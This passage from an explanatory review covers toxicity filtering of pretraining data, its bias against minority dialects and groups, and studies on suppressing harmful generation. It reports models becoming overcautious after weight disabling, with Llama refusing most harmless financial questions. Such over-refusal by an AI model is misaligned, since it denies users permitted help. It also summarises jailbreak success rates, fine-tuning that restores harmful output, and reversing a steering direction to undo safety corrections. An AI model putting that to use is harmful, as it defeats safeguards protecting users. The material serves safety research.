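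They had to disable only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Disabling a similar set of weights chosen at random had essentially no effect. The researchers used known attacks to get past the models' refusals and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a harmless reply, to 1, for full and useful compliance. In one such test, disabling the weights reduced the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 0.55 to 0.04 and that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B from 0.17 to almost zero.

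Different kinds of harm shared many of these weights. The researchers identified weights using requests for malware and deliberately excluded hate speech from the examples, yet disabling those weights also reduced hate speech. The finding therefore applies to some toxic text as well as dangerous instructions.

Orgad and colleagues then asked the models whether various requests were harmful. Llama still recognised practically all the harmful ones, but it also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. Qwen2.5 14B recognised 90% of the harmful requests, down from 99%, and flagged 8% of the harmless ones, up from none. It also refused to answer 91% of these questions until the researchers supplied the beginning of an answer. Both models could still explain why a request was harmful, though not quite as well as before.

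The ability to recognize harmful requests thus survived, but a forum could not use it directly. Most posts on a typical forum are harmless, so a moderator that flagged a third of the harmless ones would be of little use. The harmless requests in this test were deliberate counterparts to harmful ones, so the error rate on ordinary posts might be lower. Judging whether a request is harmful also differs from judging whether a post is abusive, the task Longpre and colleagues tested.

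The procedure also made the models more cautious in general. Llama refused 2.3% of harmless questions about financial advice before the procedure and 70.1% after it. The Qwen models usually still answered, but often apologised first. Orgad and colleagues describe their results as an insight into how models work and do not offer the procedure as a finished safeguard.

### When the two abilities can be separated

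The two sets of results are compatible because the researchers intervened at different times. Orgad and colleagues disabled harmful generation in models already trained on text about harmful subjects, so the models kept most of what they needed to recognise harm. Longpre and colleagues removed the text before training, so their models had less material from which to learn either ability.

Post-training appears to create much of the separation. When Orgad and colleagues allowed factual accuracy to fall by up to five percentage points, they could reduce harmful answers by 92.2% in the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B but by only 47.5% in the base model. They also traced the change in OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training. With the model's refusals disabled and a slightly larger loss of accuracy allowed, they could reduce harmful answers by 38.5% after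 the first stage of post-training and by 94.1% after the second, which trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. The base versions of Qwen also separated well, but they already refused some harmful requests, which suggests that their pretraining text included examples of refusals.

The separation also depended on model size. Among the post-trained Qwen models, it was clearest at 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the researchers found none at 1.5 billion. Longpre and colleagues used 1.5-billion-parameter models without safety post-training, so disabling weights in those models might have damaged other abilities too.

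Orgad and colleagues could not always disable a model's detection of harmful text without damaging its other abilities. In Qwen2.5 14B, most other abilities stayed intact. In Llama, the model's factual answers and the coherence of its writing got worse as detection did. Detecting harm in Llama seems to depend on the same parameters as understanding language in general, while generating harmful text seems to depend more on a small, separate set.

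If developers disable harmful generation after training, fine-tuning can partly restore it, a weakness that matters most for open-weight models. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the altered models on just 30 harmful examples, much of the ability to produce harmful answers returned, although many of the answers were vague or incomplete. The models had kept much of the underlying knowledge, so they had less to relearn. It is unclear whether a toxicity filter would resist fine-tuning better, because Longpre and colleagues did not try to teach their filtered models to write abuse.

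A forum that only needs to detect toxic text can avoid the trade-off by using a separate model that outputs a score and never writes to users. HateBERT, for example, is an existing language model, BERT, trained further on posts from Reddit communities that had been banned for abuse. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* lists it among the tools for filtering pretraining text, so a developer can use a model trained on a great deal of abuse to filter abuse from another model's training data. A separate detector can also screen a chatbot's conversations, but the chatbot still has to understand an abusive message well enough to reply sensibly.

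## Harmless text that filters remove

Filters can't directly measure the harm a document would do, so they rely on signs that correlate with abuse, such as slurs, names for minorities, dialect and sexual vocabulary. Harmless text can contain the same signs, and filters mistakenly remove some of it. This weakens the case for removal, which assumes that filters take out little besides harmful text.

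Classifiers learn these signs from their training examples. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two causes. People who post abuse often aim it at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are unusually common in abusive comments. The people who label comments are also often unfamiliar with African American English and mistake it for abuse. A classifier trained on their labels learns to give higher scores to text that contains these words or uses this dialect, even when the text is harmless.

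### Abuse, replies to abuse and ordinary text

A precise filter would remove the abusive statement "Jews are born greedy" but keep a reply that repeats those words to reject them, explaining that the charge comes from medieval stereotypes. It would also keep a description of how to examine a wart by scraping off skin until tiny blood clots show. That description has nothing to do with abuse, yet *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* reports that it was flagged by the toxicity classifier used to build Dolma, an open pretraining collection.

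The statement about Jews and the reply come from Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. They tested classifiers on hateful statements paired with replies written by experts. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly marked 20% of the replies as hateful and missed 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4 did better, wrongly marking 9% of the replies and missing 20% of the hateful statements. The margins of error are several points wide. Some classifiers failed outright, including one built to detect fake news that flagged 98% of the posts that corrected misinformation.

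### Why a small error rate removes so much

When harmful text is rare, the harmless share of what is removed rises quickly with the filter's error rate. In an invented example, 1% of 100,000 documents are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It removes 900 harmful documents and 4,950 harmless ones, so about 85% of what it removes is harmless. If 4% of the documents were harmful, about 57% of what it removed would still be harmless.

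OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes a filter that removed violent and sexual images from the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures used to train DALL·E 2, an image generator. The filter took out about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images didn't break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI accepted this deliberately because it reasoned that it could teach a model new things later but would struggle to make it forget. The experiments by Longpre and colleagues, in which fine-tuning did not repair toxicity detection, suggest that later teaching is not always so easy.

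A filter's errors affect some subjects and some people much more than others. If the errors were random, losing 5% of the harmless material would matter little.

### The C4 word list

C4's makers filtered it with a list of "bad words" originally written to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt C4 without the list to see what it had removed. The list had excluded 30 million of 395 million documents (8%) but 21% of the text, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

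Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Words for sexual orientations were more likely to appear in excluded documents than words for races or ethnicities. When the researchers read a small sample, they judged 22% of the documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the sample was text that C4's makers wanted to exclude, but the list also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people, including documents about same-sex marriage.

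The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues used software to estimate each document's dialect and found that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

The dialect software is unreliable, however. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to check C4 texts that the same software had assigned to the dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts where the software was least confident and in only 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42% figure may therefore partly reflect how often the blocklist removed pages about rap music.

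The direction of the effect is more certain. Using a separate tool that detects grammar, Deas and colleagues found that the list reduced the frequency of every dialect feature they tracked. Omitting "is", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and became much rarer. They also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality, and most were more likely to keep White mainstream English than African American English.

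### How filtering affects a model's grasp of minority text

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, measured what happens to a model trained on such data. They removed documents from C4 that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the collection, and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on each version. (These thresholds are not comparable with those of Longpre and colleagues, who removed more of C4 at 0.3 than this team did at 0.2.)

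The researchers then measured each model's loss, the penalty for poor predictions, on new text. The strictest filter raised the loss by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic. The model trained with that filter predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

The damage was worst for text by or about minorities. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about women. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model had the lowest loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised the loss on those sentences the most. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on tweets in African American English than on White-aligned tweets (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

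A small increase in loss can accompany a large change in what a model writes. Welbl and colleagues show this for filters that screen a model's output. If a filter accepts a text of *n* tokens with a probability of at least *ε*, it raises the loss per token on that text by at most −ln(*ε*)/*n*. If a filter rejected nine out of ten 100-token texts that mention a woman, the loss on those texts would rise by at most ln(10)/100, or about 0.02 per token, even though the system would have almost stopped writing about women.

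Welbl and colleagues also had people rate the models' output and found that, after strong filtering, most of the continuations that Perspective scored as very likely to be toxic were false alarms. Of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower such scores might remove mentions of gay people instead of abuse.

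Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reduced toxic generation in GPT-2 after pretraining. When they used a toxicity classifier to steer the model's activations, its perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the average loss) rose 2.1-fold on harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Some of the overall increase probably arose because they trained the classifier on website comments but tested the model on tweets. But the gap between groups also widened as they strengthened the detoxification. People who compared the model's continuations found that all four detoxification methods in the study made them more likely to go off topic, especially after openings in African American English.

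These experiments used small, old models, and Xu and colleagues did not filter pretraining data. The findings are still relevant because pretraining filters also depend on classifiers trained on the same kind of labels.

### How OpenAI corrected its image filter

To check the filter for DALL·E 2, OpenAI trained one test model on the full set of images and another on the filtered set. Given the prompt "a ceo", the first model produced mostly men and the second almost exclusively men. The filter had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%.

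OpenAI suggested two possible reasons why its filter removed more images of women than of men. The original images may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and the classifier may have been biased. Only the classifier's bias would be an error by the filter. If more of the sexual images on the web show women, even a perfect filter would remove more images of women.

OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose half the images in a dataset show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cat images and 75% of the dog images, leaving two cat images for every dog image. If the developer doubles the loss on every dog image, the model trains as though each one appeared twice, which restores the balance.

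To do this without choosing the categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate the probability *P* that an image came from the unfiltered dataset rather than the filtered one. It then weighted each image by *P*/(1 − *P*), so an image with a *P* of 0.8 counts four times. OpenAI kept the classifier simple so that it would recognise broad categories and not just copy the filter's decisions. With the new weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original levels.

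Reweighting makes the remaining pictures of women count for more, but it can't restore the variety lost with the pictures the filter removed. For the next version, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual images and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This kept more of the data and reduced the bias against generating women.

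### What newer comparisons found

A developer's choice of filter affects which people the training data mention. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied seven filters to samples of web pages that named people whose gender and origin they could look up. They used "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and for minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

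| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to pages upvoted on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

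The C4 list removed mentions of Western women nearly twice as often as mentions of Western men. Some of these removals were probably intended, since pornographic actor was the occupation that it and the other harm filters removed most often among Western women. Perspective, at a threshold of 0.8, removed very little from any group. The Hatebase list is meant to catch hate speech, but its five most frequent matches included the phrase "married to".

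The last two filters in the table select for quality and remove toxic text poorly. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that the other filters had flagged. The Reddit filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. The toxicity classifiers also disagreed with each other, with profanity-check flagging only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Outsiders often can't tell which errors affect a particular model, because developers now disclose less about their filters than they used to, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports.

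In June 2026, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* reported similar differences by gender among web sentences that at least one of four pretraining filters had flagged. The C4 list flagged 77% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. Three guardrails from different organisations showed the same pattern.

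These percentages show that the C4 list accounts for more of the flags on some groups than on others. They don't measure how likely a filter is to remove a sentence about a transgender person, because the comparison included only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The filters also differed, with Hatebase flagging transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones and HateBERT flagging almost nothing.

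The filters also missed some harmful text. Of the sentences that passed all four filters, one guardrail marked 2,948 as toxic or as harmful portrayals of people.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tried to train a classifier to distinguish "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" pages, which discuss harm without promoting it, as a history of riots does. They estimate that 2.1% of C4 is toxic and 6.8% is topical, so a filter that removed both would remove about three topical pages for every toxic one. In Common Crawl, which had not been filtered for offensive words, toxic pages were slightly more common than topical ones (4.1% and 3.4%).

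The researchers wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4o and tested it on 491 pages that experts had labelled. It identified toxic pages with 87% precision and 79% recall, compared with 80% and 51% for Perspective. Up to a third of the test pages were toxic, a far higher share than on the web. The classifier could therefore be less precise on the web, although ordinary web pages are also easier to judge.

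Running a large model on billions of pages is expensive, so Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels to train a smaller classifier, HarmFormer. Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that merely reported hateful statements or violence, and its precision in the hate and violence category was only 59%. GPT-4o had trouble with the same pages, so HarmFormer probably learned some of these mistakes from it.

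### Which losses a better classifier would prevent

A better classifier would keep the description of the wart and the reply about medieval stereotypes. GPT-4 made less than half as many mistakes on such replies as Perspective did, and newer models should do better. Token-level filters would also keep some harmless text. Even with both improvements, an accurate filter would remove more images of women than of men, so a developer would still need to reweight the data or add more.

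Better classifiers help less when people disagree about what is harmful. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and weighed the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. The researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures are not the filters' error rates on the web.

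The students also disagreed with each other. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but because most answers were "keep", much of that agreement could have come from chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The students disagreed most clearly about advertisements for sexual services. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible. Someone has to decide whether such sentences should be kept before a classifier can learn to label them correctly.

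Clearer definitions can reduce disagreement between annotators. The two experts who labelled pages for Mendu and colleagues followed written guidelines and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, while the people who rated toxicity for Welbl and colleagues reached 0.49. But even people who share a background can disagree on some questions. The three native speakers of African American English who worked with Deas and colleagues largely agreed on whether a text contained the dialect (a kappa of 0.75, on a similar scale), but agreed no more often than chance on whether it stereotyped the dialect's speakers (−0.02).

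Whether to remove a text can also depend on what the model is for. Some Black speakers use a racial slur among themselves in a friendly way, and Dodge and colleagues object to word lists that remove such text regardless of who is speaking. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model should not produce reclaimed slurs, because it doesn't belong to the group that reclaimed them. A chatbot's developer might therefore see little reason to keep the friendly examples. But a model that moderates a forum needs them, because a model trained only on abusive uses of the slur may flag Black users who say it to their friends.

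## Whether exposure to toxic text makes a model easier to correct

Developers usually correct a base model before they release it, so a filter's effect on users depends partly on how well that correction works. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard, argues that a model responds better to correction after reading some toxic text in pretraining. The researchers trained small models partly on posts from the forum 4chan. These models wrote more abuse than a model trained on filtered text, but less once the researchers had corrected both. The result held for several correction methods, but the paper's explanation for it has barely been tested in real language models.

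### How a rare concept could become hard to suppress

Li and colleagues start from the idea that a model represents concepts as directions among its activations. At each point in a text, a layer's activations form a list of *M* numbers, and a concept such as toxicity corresponds to a direction in that *M*-dimensional space. At most *M* directions can all be at right angles to each other, so a model that represents more than *M* concepts must use some directions that overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

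To steer a model away from toxicity, an engineer subtracts a multiple of the toxicity direction *u* from the activations *v*:

*v*′ = *v* − *αu*

This also moves the activations along any other concept's direction *w*, because *v*′·*w* = *v*·*w* − *α*(*u*·*w*). If *u* and *w* both have length one, *u*·*w* is the cosine of the angle between them. Moving the activations ten units away from toxicity therefore also shifts them along *w*, by one unit if the cosine is 0.1 and by eight if it is 0.8. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, call these unintended shifts "collateral damage".

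Li and colleagues suggest that a rare concept is especially likely to share its direction with unrelated, more common concepts, so suppressing the rare one damages the others. More examples in the training text would give the concept a more separate direction, and an engineer could then suppress it more strongly before the model's other abilities suffered. If this is right, filtering out toxic text makes toxicity a rare concept and therefore harder to suppress.

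They define a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction *vᵢ* and any other concept's direction *vⱼ*:

*Eᵢ* = max |*vᵢ*·*vⱼ*|, for all *j* ≠ *i*

They ignore the sign of the cosine because opposite directions, which have a cosine of −1, are also entangled. Pushing against one pushes towards the other.

Some entanglement is unavoidable. With *N* directions in *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least √[(*N* − *M*)/((*N* − 1)*M*)]. The researchers tested their idea on a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, so the minimum is √(8/44), or 0.43. This is because the squared cosines between all the directions, counting each direction with itself, must add up to at least *N*²/*M*, which here is 144/4 = 36. Each direction has a cosine of 1 with itself, contributing 12 of the 36. The other 24 come from 12 × 11 = 132 pairings of different directions,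 so their average squared cosine is at least 0.182. The largest squared cosine can't be smaller than the average, so the largest entanglement is at least √0.182, or 0.43.

The toy model, a tiny version of the network used in language models, learned to predict sequences from three generators, each of which produced four different sequences. Li and colleagues made one generator's sequences rarer than the others, to varying degrees, and trained the model ten times on each mixture. The rare sequences had more entangled directions than the rest. As they became more common, their entanglement fell sharply but only approached the average for the other sequences, about 0.8, which is still far above the minimum of 0.43.

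### Adding 4chan posts to the training text

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They used the same amount of C4, which they treated as clean, for every version and added enough 4chan posts to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the training data. The total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens as the share of 4chan posts increased. They trained two models on each mixture.

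As the share of 4chan data rose, the models became steadily better at judging whether a text from ToxiGen was toxic, as Longpre and colleagues also found. General ability hardly changed. Among versions trained on the same number of tokens, accuracy on MMLU rose from 31.2% without 4chan to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. These scores are all low, since random guessing would score 25%. The models' average on eight other tests stayed at 51% or 52%.

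The researchers then trained probes to recognise toxicity from the activations of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the 25% model than in the clean one. The 25% model also had more heads where the probes were especially accurate, which are the heads engineers use for steering.

In another test, they listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 11 toxic tokens for the model trained on 4chan data and six for the clean model. Most tokens on both lists were fragments with no obvious connection to abuse.

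### How the models responded to correction

Li and colleagues steered each model by shifting the activations of its 30 best heads, at three strengths. They also tried prompting the model to be respectful and avoid toxic content. Each model continued 3,000 openings from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored the results from 0 to 100. They measured damage to the model's other abilities by recording its loss on ordinary web pages. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model.

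| Correction | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
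| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

On ToxiGen, weak steering reduced the 10% model's toxicity from 49.50 to 16.25 and raised its loss by only 0.03. The clean model needed strong steering to reach a toxicity of 19.82, which left its loss at 2.88. Its perplexity was then about 18, equivalent to choosing among 18 equally likely tokens, compared with 14 for the 10% model.

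The advantage was much smaller on RealToxicityPrompts. The 10% model with weak steering matched the clean model with medium steering, at a slightly lower loss (2.65 against 2.72). With stronger steering, the advantage disappeared. The 10% model scored 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, and the clean model scored 13.33 at a loss of 2.88.

The prompt also worked better on the 10% model. On RealToxicityPrompts, it nearly halved that model's toxicity but had almost no effect on the clean model, and it did not raise the 10% model's loss.

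Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the models in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers left the clean model with a ToxiGen score of 39.27 and the 10% model with 37.62, a small difference for an experiment with two models per mixture. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to give a better answer a higher probability than a worse one, produced a much larger difference, with scores of 38.86 for the clean model and 27.45 for the 10% model. On RealToxicityPrompts, the scores were 29.67 and 13.02. The 10% model was therefore much less toxic on both tests, and its loss was only 0.02 higher. The DPO results are stronger evidence for the benefit of exposure than the steering results, which depended on the test.

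Beyond 10% to 15%, adding more 4chan made the corrected models more toxic again. With steering, toxicity on ToxiGen was lowest at 10% and then rose, though it stayed below the clean model's. After DPO, it was lowest at 15% (26.88) and rose to 29.34 at 20%. The entanglement argument alone doesn't predict this reversal, since more examples should not make a direction less distinct. One possible reason is that the base model keeps getting more toxic after its direction for toxicity has stopped becoming more distinct. Li and colleagues advise developers to experiment to find the best share of toxic data for their own models.

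They also tested an automated jailbreak that searches for a string of text to add to a harmful request. It succeeded on 80% of 200 requests to the clean model and 82% of those to the 10% model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be due to chance. Strong steering also damaged the 10% model's command of language more than the clean model's, which may have made it less able to write a harmful answer.

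### Whether entanglement explains the results

Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy model. Their probes on Olmo-1B measured how well a direction separates toxic text from harmless text, but not how much that direction overlaps with the directions for other concepts.

The steering results also fit the explanation poorly. If toxicity has a less entangled direction in the 10% model, steering at the same strength should damage that model less. Weak steering raised the loss by 0.03 in both models, but medium steering raised it by 0.23 in the 10% model and 0.12 in the clean one, and strong steering raised it by 0.61 and 0.28 respectively. The same setting may have moved the 10% model's activations further, so the comparison does not rule out lower entanglement. But it suggests that the 10% model did better because steering reduced its toxicity more, even though its other abilities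 suffered at least as much.

There is better evidence that frequent concepts are easier to edit. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 kinds of fact, such as the capitals of countries. For each kind, they looked for a linear formula that approximated how the model got from a subject (France) to an answer (Paris). They then used the formula to edit the subject's representation and checked whether the model gave the intended new answer. The edits succeeded more often when the subject and answer appeared together more often in the training text, with a correlation of 0.82.

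Stars and their constellations, for example, appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, named the right constellation 84% of the time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. A model can thus recall a rare fact without representing it in a form that engineers can easily change.

The same study suggests that larger models may benefit less from exposure. Edits worked almost every time once a subject and its answer had appeared together about 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's training text, but OLMo-7B needed only about 1,000 times. Merullo and colleagues caution that they tested only three models. If toxicity follows the same pattern, a large model might learn a usable direction from the toxic text that a filter misses.

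Mendu and colleagues estimated that 2.1% of C4's pages are toxic. If those pages are of average length, the clean model was trained on about 400 million toxic tokens. The thresholds don't carry over directly, because toxicity is a much broader concept than the capital of France, but toxic text was hardly rare in the clean model's training data.

A concept's frequency is also a poor guide to how well engineers can steer a model towards it. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) steered a model towards nine concepts by changing which of its specialised subnetworks processed each token. Neither of two measures of rarity predicted how well the steering worked. But the study compared different concepts within a trained model, so it does not show what happens to a concept when a developer adds examples of it. It also used a different kind of steering than Li and colleagues did.

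Probe accuracy has similar limits. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) notes that how well a concept's examples separate does not always predict how well steering works. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) suggests a reason. Across 24 families of concepts, steering had the largest effect on concepts that a simple linear readout could detect at the model's output. Some other concepts were present in the activations, but steering had no effect on them because their directions did not line up with the output.

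Exposure might also help by making a model's activations respond more consistently to different kinds of abuse. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when individual examples of a concept shift the activations in similar directions. Training on 4chan could increase this consistency even if the toxicity direction still overlapped with other directions as much as before.

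Overlap should matter less in wider models, which have more dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that if directions are spread roughly evenly, the average squared cosine between two of them is 1/*M*, where *M* is the number of dimensions. A typical cosine is then about 0.5 in the toy model, which has four dimensions, and 0.03 in Olmo-1B, which has 1,024 according to Li and colleagues. A single concept could still overlap heavily with a few others. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that the loss caused by overlap is inversely proportional to width in toy models, and that language models fit this pattern. The toy model therefore probably exaggerates how much a rare concept interferes with others.

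### Other differences between the clean and toxic models

The 10% model was trained on more text than the clean model because Li and colleagues added 4chan posts without removing any C4. They matched token counts only when comparing MMLU scores, not when testing steering. A stricter test would add the same amount of harmless text to the clean model's training data, much as *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* compared removing toxic sentences with removing harmless ones. The extra text probably doesn't explain the result, though. Before steering, the 10% model predicted ordinary web pages slightly worse than the clean model, so it had not simply become a better language model.

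A difference in style is harder to dismiss. The posts came from 4chan's politics board, where people write short, informal messages, unlike the text of a typical web page. A model trained on both may associate abuse with that style. Steering it away from toxicity, or prompting it to be respectful, could then move it away from forum posts in general and back towards the style of the web pages in C4.

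The probe results count somewhat against style as the cause, because the probes also got better at recognising toxicity in ToxiGen, whose texts do not come from 4chan. Researchers could separate style from toxicity by training one model on harmless forum posts and another on toxic pages from ordinary websites, but Li and colleagues tried neither. If style turned out to be the cause, adding toxic text could still help a developer, but only if most of it came from a recognisable source.

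### Evidence from other models

The closest experiments so far used models with 1.7 billion parameters, still far smaller than commercial ones. They tested whether models complied with harmful requests, not whether they produced toxic language. Maini and colleagues trained one model on unfiltered web pages and another only on pages with the best safety score. After safety training, both models complied with almost no harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned both on school mathematics problems, which often weakens refusals. Afterward, the model trained on unfiltered pages complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the one trained on the safest pages complied with 43.8%.

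This only partly supports Li and colleagues. Exposure did not visibly change how well the first correction worked, but it made the correction slightly more durable. Keeping only the safest pages may also have removed useful text on other subjects.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from several of the same researchers, using models of the same size. They trained some models on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, then added harmful material that they had rewritten with warnings or turned into refusals. A model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe base model under ordinary text generation. Probes also separated safe text from harmful text more cleanly when the rewritten material was introduced earlier. These results suggest that a model benefits from learning about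 harmful behaviour, but they don't show that it has to be trained on the original harmful text.

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) report evidence on the other side in *IF-GUIDE*. They trained several models with up to about a billion parameters from scratch and had each model continue each opening from a set of RealToxicityPrompts 25 times. They then took the toxicity score of the worst continuation of each opening, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged these scores. Pythia-1B scored 0.585 when trained on unfiltered text, and 0.437 after DPO. When trained on filtered text, with clean text replacing what the filter removed, it scored 0.375 without any correction.

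The filter had an advantage in this test because it used the same classifier that later scored the models. When the researchers scored the same continuations with a classifier for subtler toxicity, filtering and DPO scored almost the same, at 0.404 and 0.401. This shows that a small model can do as well with a filter alone as with exposure followed by DPO. The researchers did not apply DPO to the filtered model, so their results don't show whether filtering made it harder to correct.

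Coalson and colleagues got a much better result by keeping the toxic text and training the model against it. They estimated which tokens in the training text contributed most to toxic output, selected up to 2% of all tokens, and penalised the model for giving them a high probability. This lowered Pythia-1B's score to 0.118, and adding DPO lowered it to 0.097. The penalty also raised the model's perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2, making its writing less fluent. A model can learn from toxic text without learning to imitate it if developers identify what it should avoid during training.

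Engineers can also steer existing models well without adding toxic text to their pretraining. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports a method that cut the rate of toxic outputs by a factor of about 30 to 50 with only small increases in perplexity. *GAPS* (2026) adjusts how strongly it steers each dimension of the activations. In Gemma-3 4B, this preserved more of the model's MMLU score than other methods did at the same level of toxicity, though it made little difference in a smaller Qwen model. The less steering harms a model's other abilities, the less developers gain from a cleaner toxicity direction. Nobody appears to have tested these methods on models trained with different amounts of toxic text.

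Even if exposure helps against toxicity, it may not help against other harms. O'Brien and colleagues, who successfully filtered out text relevant to biological weapons, suggest that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it, whereas developers can suppress dangerous knowledge by leaving it out of the training data.

### Whether the correction lasts

A developer who adds toxic text to pretraining needs the later correction to last. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen1.5 models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, but first fine-tuned one of the copies on 1,000 answers that complied with harmful requests. After safety training, both copies refused almost every harmful request. But when the researchers then fine-tuned both on harmful answers, the copy with earlier exposure started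 complying sooner at all three sizes.

They also found signs of the earlier exposure before this relapse, while the exposed copies were refusing. The copies' activations generally contained more words for harmful goals and methods, especially in the middle and later layers. However, this exposure came from fine-tuning that directly taught the models to comply. Pretraining on abusive posts might have a weaker or different effect.

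*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that models tend to return to patterns from pretraining with further training, and that this tendency grows with the size of the model and its pretraining data. A large model that had read 4chan could therefore drift back towards a more toxic starting point. The results from Maini and colleagues point the other way, since the model with the safest pretraining text relapsed most. But they measured compliance with harmful requests, and a model might drift back towards abusive language without becoming more compliant.

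Someone with access to a model's parameters can also deliberately undo a correction. Coalson and colleagues found a direction that suppressed toxicity in the version of Pythia-1B they had trained to avoid toxic text. When they pushed the model's activations in the opposite direction, it produced toxic text for nearly every prompt.

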